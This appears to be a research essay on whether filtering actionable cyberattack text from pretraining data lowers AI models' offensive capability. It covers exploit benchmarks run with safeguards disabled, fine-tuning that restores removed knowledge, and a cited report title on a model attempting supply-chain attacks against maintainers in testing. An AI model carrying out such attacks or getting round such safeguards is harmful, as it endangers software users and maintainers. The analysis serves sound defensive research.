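Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. Its Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each in computing fees. Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person with no specialised expertise could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon.

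Anthropic's results on speed and cost support this better than its results on expertise, because no novices took part. The researchers prepared the vulnerable machines, analysis tools and automatic checks, and switched off the models' safeguards. They also tested Firefox's JavaScript engine by itself rather than the whole browser. An attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

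A model can even produce better instructions than the published ones. jixiaxue 知识库 (2026), a Chinese site that reposted an Anthropic article, describes Mythos Preview's results on ExploitBench, a test with 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model ran code of its choice through 21 of them. For one flaw, the public exploit worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. One of the benchmark's creators and the public exploit's author had earlier discussed the approach Mythos Preview used and dismissed it as too complicated.

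Other tests support this. In *ExploitGym*, where agents try to turn known flaws into attacks, Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120, again without safeguards. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan gave two agents a flaw that had no public exploit. The agents developed their own exploits by reading the source code, debugging, and trial and error, and solved most of his challenges in less than an hour.

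### When the model finds the flaw itself

In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover unknown flaws and work out new attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems "without a person guiding each step".

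*Path to Astra* includes evidence from tests led by experts. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to go from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI ran its benchmarks with the access it gives approved defenders, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get the same results.

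Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, but this is weaker evidence. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the benchmark supplies the known flaw, the patch and both versions of the program. OpenAI was also worried that Astra's training data had included the flaws, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores on this test of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's drop from 100% could mean that published write-ups had helped it on ExploitBench, or that the newer flaws were harder and the scoring stricter. During the second test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

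### What happens to a label that assumes a weak reader

CyberGym and Astra cause different problems for a label based on a novice reader. A 24-word description is much more actionable than the label suggests if a model can act on it. The description becomes less actionable again if the model doesn't need it, because the model would have succeeded anyway. An invented example with three readers shows both effects. The first reader is the IT support worker from the earlier experiment, who had a day to copy passwords from a practice server.

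| Reader | Success with no text | With a description | With a full walkthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support worker alone | 2% | 4% | 42% |
| Support worker with a capable model | 15% | 60% | 75% |
| Model that plans its own attacks | 90% | 92% | 95% |

The description's actionability is 0.02 for the support worker alone, 0.45 for the worker with a model and 0.02 for the independent model. Reducing the walkthrough to a description lowers the chance of success by 38 percentage points for the worker alone, 15 for the worker with a model and 3 for the independent model. A filter aimed at instructions therefore works best against the worker alone. To work against the worker with a model, it would have to remove descriptions too. Removing any text about this attack makes almost no difference to the independent model.

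An actionability filter can still be useful, because a model that never saw attack instructions in training might never become the third reader. None of the experiments above tested whether such a model could infer the instructions from the rest of its training data, because they all used models that had already finished training.

### From an intrusion report to an attack plan

None of these tests started with an intrusion report, so their results may not apply to intrusion reports. A CVE entry describes a flaw that exists wherever people run the same software, while an intrusion report mostly describes what someone did inside one company's network, often with ordinary tools.

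Version B, which only names a tool, is in some ways easier to rebuild than an attack on a new flaw, because the reader could look up the tool's manual instead of having to discover something. Professional teams already turn descriptions into attack plans, as MITRE's did with ATT&CK. Leaving out the command does very little to stop a reader with that training from rebuilding the attack.

However, a report can't supply details of the next victim. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests agents inside simulated networks and, like CyberGym, varies how much they are told. At the lowest level, an agent receives only the address of the machine where it starts. The next level adds a map of the network, and the highest adds CVE numbers and hints. Version C contains something like the hints, since a reader learns that passwords stolen from a file server opened the booking system. But a map of Harrow Freight's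 network doesn't help anyone attack another company.

A developer could adapt this design to measure how much intrusion reports help an attacker. Three groups of agents would attack a practice network. The first would read an intrusion report about a similar company beforehand, the second would read the same report without its commands, and the third would read no report. The difference between the first two groups' results would show how much the commands help that model.

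### Why working code may still matter

Defenders of a weak-reader label can reasonably reply that most attackers aren't experts. Xiao and colleagues agree that writing exploits was historically the step that depended most on scarce expertise. If 1,000 people want to attack a product and 10 can write the exploit themselves, publishing working code could raise the number of possible attackers from 10 to several hundred. Removing the code but leaving the description would protect the product from most of those attackers.

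This reply is weak because a novice no longer has to work alone. Commercial safeguards make the strongest models hard to misuse, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested open-weight models on 70 narrow cyber tasks and found that the best ones performed about as well as the most capable closed models released four or five months earlier. One of them, GLM-5.2, was comparable to GPT-5.3-Codex. These results don't guarantee 90% on CVE-Bench, but they make an unaided beginner a poor choice of reference reader.

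Working code also saves time and money, even for people who could do without it. Missing details added about 12 hours per flaw to the work of Mu's analysts, and a Windows exploit cost Xiao and colleagues $2,000. A downloaded copy is free, and thousands of people can use it on the day it appears, before most organisations have installed the fix.

Exploit code that somebody has already tested is also more reliable. An attacker may get only one chance before a crash alerts the victim, so an exploit that usually fails isn't much use. Even strong models are inconsistent. When Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts at each of 18 Firefox flaws, it produced a crash every time for only seven of them. Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

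The gap between crashes and exploits best supports the reply. Opus 4.8 could crash Windows through 15 of the 21 flaws but couldn't turn any of them into an attack that took control. A filter that removed complete exploits and left descriptions of flaws would therefore still remove the part that someone relying on that model couldn't make themselves. This would be true of fewer flaws for a user of Mythos Preview.

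### Published exploit code and later attacks

Attackers are more likely to target flaws with published exploit code, as we would expect if working code matters. For this reason, FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses published exploit code as one of its predictors when estimating the probability that attackers will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days.

Published exploit code can predict attacks without causing them. Popular software attracts both researchers who publish exploits and criminals who want victims, so publication and attacks could go together even if no criminal ever read the researchers' code. Suppose attackers exploit 20% of 1,000 flaws in popular products and 1% of 1,000 flaws in obscure ones, whether or not anyone has published code.

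| Flaws | Number | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Popular, code published | 800 | 160 |
| Popular, no code | 200 | 40 |
| Obscure, code published | 100 | 1 |
| Obscure, no code | 900 | 9 |

Overall, attackers exploit 161 of the 900 flaws with published code (18%) and 49 of the 1,100 without it (4%). Published code appears to make an attack four times as likely, although it has no effect in this example. Comparing flaws within the same group reveals this, but people studying real data can't be sure they have found every relevant difference between flaws. For instance, both researchers and criminals are drawn to flaws that are easy to exploit.

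Attacks sometimes begin before exploit code is published, as they did with the Microsoft Exchange exploit that GitHub removed. Security companies can also write detection rules more easily for an exploit they have seen, so attacks that use published code may be more likely to show up in the data.

Even so, publishing exploit code probably causes some of the attacks that follow. The WannaCry worm of 2017, which Xiao and colleagues date to 59 days after Microsoft's patch, spread using exploit code that had leaked online about four weeks earlier. Attackers could have studied the patch for a month before the leak, but the worm appeared only after the leak. One case can't show how large the average effect is. Better evidence would come from comparing attacks on the same flaw before and after its code appeared, with similar flaws as a control.

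Even a large effect would be an argument for care in publishing exploits, and only indirectly for filtering training data, because an exploit removed from a corpus is still on the internet. The EPSS relation also comes partly from years when writing an exploit took an expert days or weeks. If a model can write one in an hour, published code should make less difference, and a developer who relies on older data will overestimate how much the filter protects.

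### Stating the reader and revising it

A developer should record the reference reader and the date with each label. For October 2026, the reader might be the computer science graduate described earlier, with the best model anyone can download and $2,000 for computing. The budget is about what one Windows exploit cost in Xiao and colleagues' test. The model has to be downloadable because the developer can't count on another company's safeguards to restrain it.

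The developer should revise this description whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears. The developer should also allow for delay, since a model trained on the filtered corpus may still be in use a year or more after the threshold is set. AISI's gap of four or five months gives a rough idea of what will be downloadable by early 2027, though AISI cautions against using it to predict how future open models will compare.

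If the developer has kept the four rubric scores for each document, they can account for a more capable reader by lowering the threshold, without labelling everything again. But a lower threshold soon removes useful text. The rewritten Version C, without its command, scores 3 points, as do typical mitigation advice, behavioural detection rules and narrative summaries of intrusions. A filter strict enough to remove Version C would remove these too, which would make it nearly a topic filter.

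Before going that far, the developer could run the reference reader's model on a few practice attacks, with and without the descriptions. If the descriptions raise its success rate from 10% to 60%, removing them might be worth the loss to defenders. If the model already succeeds 90% of the time without them, the developer should keep the defensive text and focus on controlling who can use the model.

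## Would removing instructional text make a trained model less capable of attack?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that removes cybersecurity text from pretraining data by actionability and then measures how well the resulting model can attack. Roland and colleagues come closest in cybersecurity, but they sorted papers by topic and tested their models' knowledge rather than their ability to break into systems. The best evidence comes from two 2025 experiments on weapons and biology. In both, models trained on filtered data knew less about the hazard, but the size of the effect varied a lot, and neither experiment tested whether a model could help someone carry out a harmful task.

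### Filtering text about weapons

For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair trained on unfiltered data, and the other trained only on documents that scored below a threshold for harmful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear content. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Otherwise, the filtered model might have done worse just because it had less data.

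They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Guessing gives 25%. Accuracy was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it, and Chen and colleagues express the change relative to guessing:

> relative score = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. The reported error on each score is 0.4 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The filtered model showed no significant loss in prose, code, general knowledge, harmless chemistry and biology, or maths, though the maths results were noisier.

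The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so it had little hazardous knowledge for filtering to remove. Chen and colleagues also tried several thresholds and highlight the result at one of them, which may make the filter look slightly more effective than it is.

Some of the remaining 5.8 points may come from a test-taking shortcut rather than knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model that had partly learned this shortcut would beat the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any biology, and filtering out weapons text would not remove the shortcut.

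### A good classifier that made a poor filter

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they generated some. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ordinary chemistry and biology questions for the harmless examples, and a version of the same model without safety training answer WMDP questions for the harmful ones.

The best classifier on this test was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to flag text that broke a written policy, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers scanned it with the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second stage.

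The model trained on the two-stage filter's output scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered model, even though that filter should have been the better one. The one-third reduction came from the small classifier alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two-stage filter failed because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents, and because harm is hard to specify in a prompt but easier to learn from examples.

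A hypothetical example shows how this could happen, assuming the filter removed only pages flagged at both stages. Suppose the small model flags 90% of hazardous pages, and Sonnet confirms 95% of those in a tidy test set but only 30% of those in the actual web corpus. Recall would then be about 86% on the test set and 27% on the corpus.

A developer building an actionability classifier could easily repeat the mistake, for example by training it on a thousand neat walkthroughs and a thousand summaries, all written by a model. The classifier might separate the two almost perfectly, but that would be little evidence of how it handles a command log pasted into a forum, or Version C of the Harrow Freight story, which has one command in the middle of a narrative.

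Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched the information they wanted to remove. This is a useful check on precision, but it can't reveal hazardous pages that the classifier missed. To find those, a developer would have to sample security pages it didn't flag. It would also be worth training small models on the output of each candidate filter before choosing one, since that was how the two-stage filter's failure was discovered.

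### A broader filter for biology

*Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at AISI and the nonprofit EleutherAI, describes a larger effect from a broader filter. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and designed a filter that works in three steps:

1. A large Llama model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents about hazardous biology.
2. A keyword search checks every training document for these terms. About 92% of pretraining documents contain fewer than two and pass without further review.
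3. A small classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 examples, reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The researchers hardly used the third step, the classifier, to filter the models' training data. In the stronger version, they dropped every document with at least two of the key terms, about 8% of the pretraining set. In the weaker version, they did the same for most of training and used the classifier only in the final stage, when the model trains on a smaller set of higher-quality text. Both versions were therefore close to topic filters, since the key terms included "pathogen".

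The researchers made two harder tests from the WMDP biology questions so that lucky guesses wouldn't hide the effect. The first left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did worse on it than the unfiltered model but retained some ability. The second test required the model to judge each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

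Chance-level performance is a much stronger result than the loss of a third. The two teams used different models and tests, but the breadth of the filters may explain part of the gap. Chen and colleagues tried to remove harmful information about weapons, while the other team deleted almost anything that sounded like dangerous biology, including a lot of legitimate science.

An actionability filter would be narrower still. It would keep the fact that intruders copy passwords from a server's memory and remove only the commands for doing so. A model trained on the filtered data would probably do nearly as well as an unfiltered one on a multiple-choice test about attacks. Such tests mostly cover facts, so a similar score wouldn't mean the filter had failed. For the same reason, neither experiment can show how removing the procedures but keeping the facts would affect a model's ability to carry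 out attacks.

### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it on the text removed from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* tested this on its own filtered models, using 305 million tokens of biology papers over about 10,000 training steps, which took around 17 hours on two chips. At the end, the filtered models still knew less than an unfiltered model. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best existing methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia-style articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

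The researchers admit that 300 million tokens isn't very many. An attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. The researchers expect finding good text to be harder, and note that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce.

This protection would be much weaker in cybersecurity. Exploit databases, penetration-testing courses and collections such as Atomic Red Team are already public, and many are neatly organised, so an attacker could download much of what an actionability filter had removed.

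An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Deep Ignorance* also tested models on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When a question came with its abstract, the filtered models answered well. Models with circuit breaking did not, so the paper recommends using both defences. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

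The same would presumably be true in cybersecurity, both for detection engineers who paste in a report and for intruders who paste in a walkthrough. A company could therefore connect the model to a library of the removed text for vetted users only, as the researchers suggest for biology. But an intruder could have the model search the web instead.

The researchers point out that an attacker could find the dangerous text with a search engine, so a model that merely repeats it adds little. In cybersecurity, a model can add much more when it works as an agent, because it can run the commands, read the error messages and change whatever didn't work. A novice who finds Version D may still get stuck at the first unexpected error, where an agent could continue.

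Another option is to replace dangerous instructions with wrong ones. The same team had Claude rewrite hazardous biology papers with false information. One version made subtle changes, and the other changed the papers so heavily that the text kept drifting into high-school biology. Adding these papers to the training data gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often made the filtered models better at the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the fake papers familiarised the models with biology and helped them guess. A developer who swaps PASSWORD-COPYING-COMMAND for a command that doesn't work can expect a similar result.

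### Why Anthropic moved away from filtering

Anthropic's published experiment had encouraging results, but Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at the company, later explained on X why Anthropic didn't consider filtering the right approach for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only very specific information had a fairly small effect on what models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and Wei thought making it work would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that check conversations, partly because it can update them when someone finds a new jailbreak.

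If the same pattern holds for cybersecurity, actionability filtering is unlikely to make a model much less capable of attack. It is appealing because it keeps dual-use text, but keeping that text makes it a narrow filter, and Wei found narrow filters weak. He did say that the tradeoff could differ for other threats, particularly in areas with little dual-use information, but cybersecurity has a great deal of it.

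Wei gave no measurements. In reply, a researcher who had worked on the biothreat experiment asked how careful the filtering was and whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects. The researcher also asked whether Anthropic had used textbook questions or tasks that a model had to carry out, and whether it had run all these experiments or was extrapolating from simpler ones. In the researcher's own project, adding more general biology had made up for most of the lost benign knowledge.

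Like Rathi and Radford, the researcher suggested a filtered model for the public and a more capable one for registered specialists. The company would make the more capable model by training a copy of the filtered one on the removed text.

Much of the disagreement arises because each side has a different kind of model in mind. Anthropic can monitor how people use its models, so a filter is worth using only if what it adds to that monitoring outweighs its drawbacks. A company that releases weights can't monitor their use once someone has downloaded them. For that company, even a filter that removes only a third of the hazardous ability might be worthwhile if it does little other damage to the model.

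### What Anthropic tried with Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic has tried to limit cyber ability in at least one model during training. It released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, and wrote in the announcement that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Anthropic also conceded that the model was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

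The announcement doesn't describe these efforts. Anthropic could have filtered the pretraining data, left cyber exercises out of later training, or trained the model to do worse at them. The announcement also reports no measured effect, and the word "experimented" doesn't imply that there was one.

Outside descriptions of Opus 4.7 are consistent with the intervention having had some success. The commentator thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, described its cyber ability as similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Its other abilities improved; for example, The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that its accuracy on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. If cyber ability normally rises with other abilities, something held it back. But it may simply have risen more slowly that month, and only a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the intervention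 could settle this.

Later results make the effect look limited or temporary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released six weeks afterwards, compares how well several models exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model starts with known crashes and must turn one into an attack that reads a secret file. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 added that model's results on the same test. None of these runs used safeguards.

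| Model | At least partial control of the program | Full working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% |
| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% |

Opus 4.7 rarely finished an exploit, but whatever Anthropic did, the model could still trigger most known flaws when someone described them. On CyberGym, which requires only a crash, it reproduced 73.1% of the flaws on its first attempt, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

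Blocking requests had a much clearer effect. With safeguards on, neither Opus 4.7 nor Opus 4.8 made any progress on the Firefox test, and on CyberGym their success rates fell to 7.1% and 1.0%. These results support Wei's preference for classifiers, at least for models that stay on a company's own servers.

### Where attack skill might come from

Opus 5 is the best evidence that a model can learn to attack without much specialized training. It produced full Firefox exploits about six times as often as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic says it didn't deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and that the model's skill probably comes from general improvements.

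AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on a simulated company network, a setting much closer to the Harrow Freight intrusion. The model completed the attack in 8 out of 10 attempts, starting from inside a network with no active defenders. AISI concluded that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly protected company networks once it has access to them.

None of this shows that attack instructions are unnecessary. Leaving out cyber exercises doesn't remove cyber text, and Opus 5's pretraining data presumably included many public exploits and walkthroughs. The flaws in the Firefox test also had public fixes before the model's training data ended in May 2026. General coding skill may have helped the model use instructions it had already read, in which case removing them could still make it less capable of attack.

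A capable model might also work out a missing instruction from harmless facts. Suppose a filter removes every copy of PASSWORD-COPYING-COMMAND. The model could still learn from one page that Windows keeps credentials in PASSWORD-PROCESS, and learn how to copy the memory of any process from the manual for TOOL-NAME, which was written for programmers investigating crashes. It would then have most of the command. Many intrusions use ordinary administrative tools like this, and a developer can't delete the manuals for those tools without making the model worse at administration.

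Larger models may be better at such inferences, in which case filtering would weaken as models grow. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medical text, but their models were small and they removed the whole subject, which left fewer related facts to combine.

Ordinary programming text could also teach the procedures that attacks depend on. Someone who writes an exploit has to reproduce a crash, inspect the program's memory, change one input at a time and test the result. Programmers do the same to fix bugs, and a corpus contains vast numbers of pages explaining how. If a model learns this method from debugging guides, it would still learn it without exploit tutorials, though from fewer examples.

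Later training could then fill the gaps. Developers now improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Cybersecurity suits this unusually well because a computer can check whether an attack worked, whereas no test of a biological weapon is as fast or cheap. ExploitBench, for example, divides each exploit into 16 steps, and according to Anthropic, automatic checks verify them. A developer could use a similar system to reward a model during training, and a model that had never read an exploit might learn to write one by trial and error.

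Reinforcement learning still needs some early success, because a model that fails every attempt gets no reward and learns nothing. Filtering could therefore slow learning on the hardest tasks, particularly those without partial credit. A company that wanted a model with little attack ability could also avoid such exercises altogether, as Anthropic says it did for Opus 5.

The case for filtering is strongest for details that a model can't work out for itself. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents and fails for general tendencies such as toxicity. Attack ability probably includes both. The undocumented behaviour of one product and the exact settings that make an unreliable exploit work are precise, rare knowledge, while the patience to keep debugging is a general tendency. An actionability filter might therefore remove a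 model's knowledge of particular attacks but leave it able to develop new ones, given enough time and a copy of the target.

### An experiment that would settle it

To find out, researchers would have to train several models that differ only in which security text they get. Four are essential:

| Model | Text removed |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None |
| Random | Security passages chosen at random |
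| Topic | Passages with the highest scores from a topic classifier |
| Actionability | Passages with the highest scores on the four-part rubric |

The last three models should lose the same number of tokens, because a topic filter that removed twenty times as much text would probably have a bigger effect for that reason alone. The random removals also have to come from security text, because random web pages would mostly cover unrelated subjects such as recipes and sport, and removing them would have no effect on the model's ability to attack. The researchers should replace everything they remove with the same unrelated text, so that all four models train for equally long.

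The filter might remove very little text. Yu and colleagues' loosest threshold selected about 15 billion tokens of security text from FineWeb's 15 trillion, or 0.1%. In a corpus of 550 billion tokens, that would be around 560 million. If 5% of it were instructional, the filter would remove 28 million tokens, or one in every 20,000. A small model might learn so little from this text that removing it would have no measurable effect, so the researchers should add more security text to the corpus before filtering it.

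Size is a harder problem. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained like those in the biothreat experiment would probably fail every realistic exploit with or without filtering, as GPT-3.5 did in the test by Fang and colleagues. Four scores of zero would prove nothing. Larger models cost much more, as a standard estimate shows:

> training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If each chip performs 400 trillion operations per second and costs $2 an hour, training a model of that size on 550 billion tokens would cost about $32,000. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens would cost about $1.25 million. The researchers would need to train several copies of each, because two models trained on identical data can differ by chance. They could save money by using smaller models and giving them partial credit for completing individual steps of an attack.

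One set of tests should measure how well the models understand threat reports. The models could read intrusion reports published after their training data ended, put the events in order, identify the techniques and write detection rules. The researchers could run those rules on practice logs and count the attacks caught and the false alarms. A second set should measure whether the models can exploit similarly recent flaws and break into practice networks. The models should also take an ordinary programming test, to check whether any loss of attack ability comes from a general loss of coding ability.

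The following invented scores show two ways the experiment might turn out.

| Model | Report comprehension | Exploitation, if instructions matter | Exploitation, if general skill matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Random | 78% | 37% | 39% |
| Topic | 70% | 34% | 39% |
| Actionability | 78% | 20% | 38% |

In the third column, the actionability filter halves the success rate and has almost no effect on defenders. In the fourth, its results barely differ from those of deleting security text at random. A gap of one or two points would be hard to interpret even with many tasks. With the 869 flaws in ExploitGym, for example, the margin of error for the difference between two models would be about 4.6 points when both succeed around 40% of the time.

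The researchers should then try to restore any capability the models lost. They could fine-tune each model on increasing amounts of the removed text, recording how much it takes to match the unfiltered model, and train all four with the same reinforcement learning. They should also repeat the attacks with a search tool, first with the removed pages blocked and then with everything available. If the gap remains after fine-tuning but disappears with search, the filter would still protect against a model running offline but do little against an agent connected to the internet.

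Before paying for the full experiment, researchers could train two models, one on all the data and one with every security text removed. The second would be useless to defenders, but it would show the most that any filter of this kind could reduce a model's ability to attack. If it learned to attack nearly as well as the first after ordinary training in programming, comparing labels would have little point.
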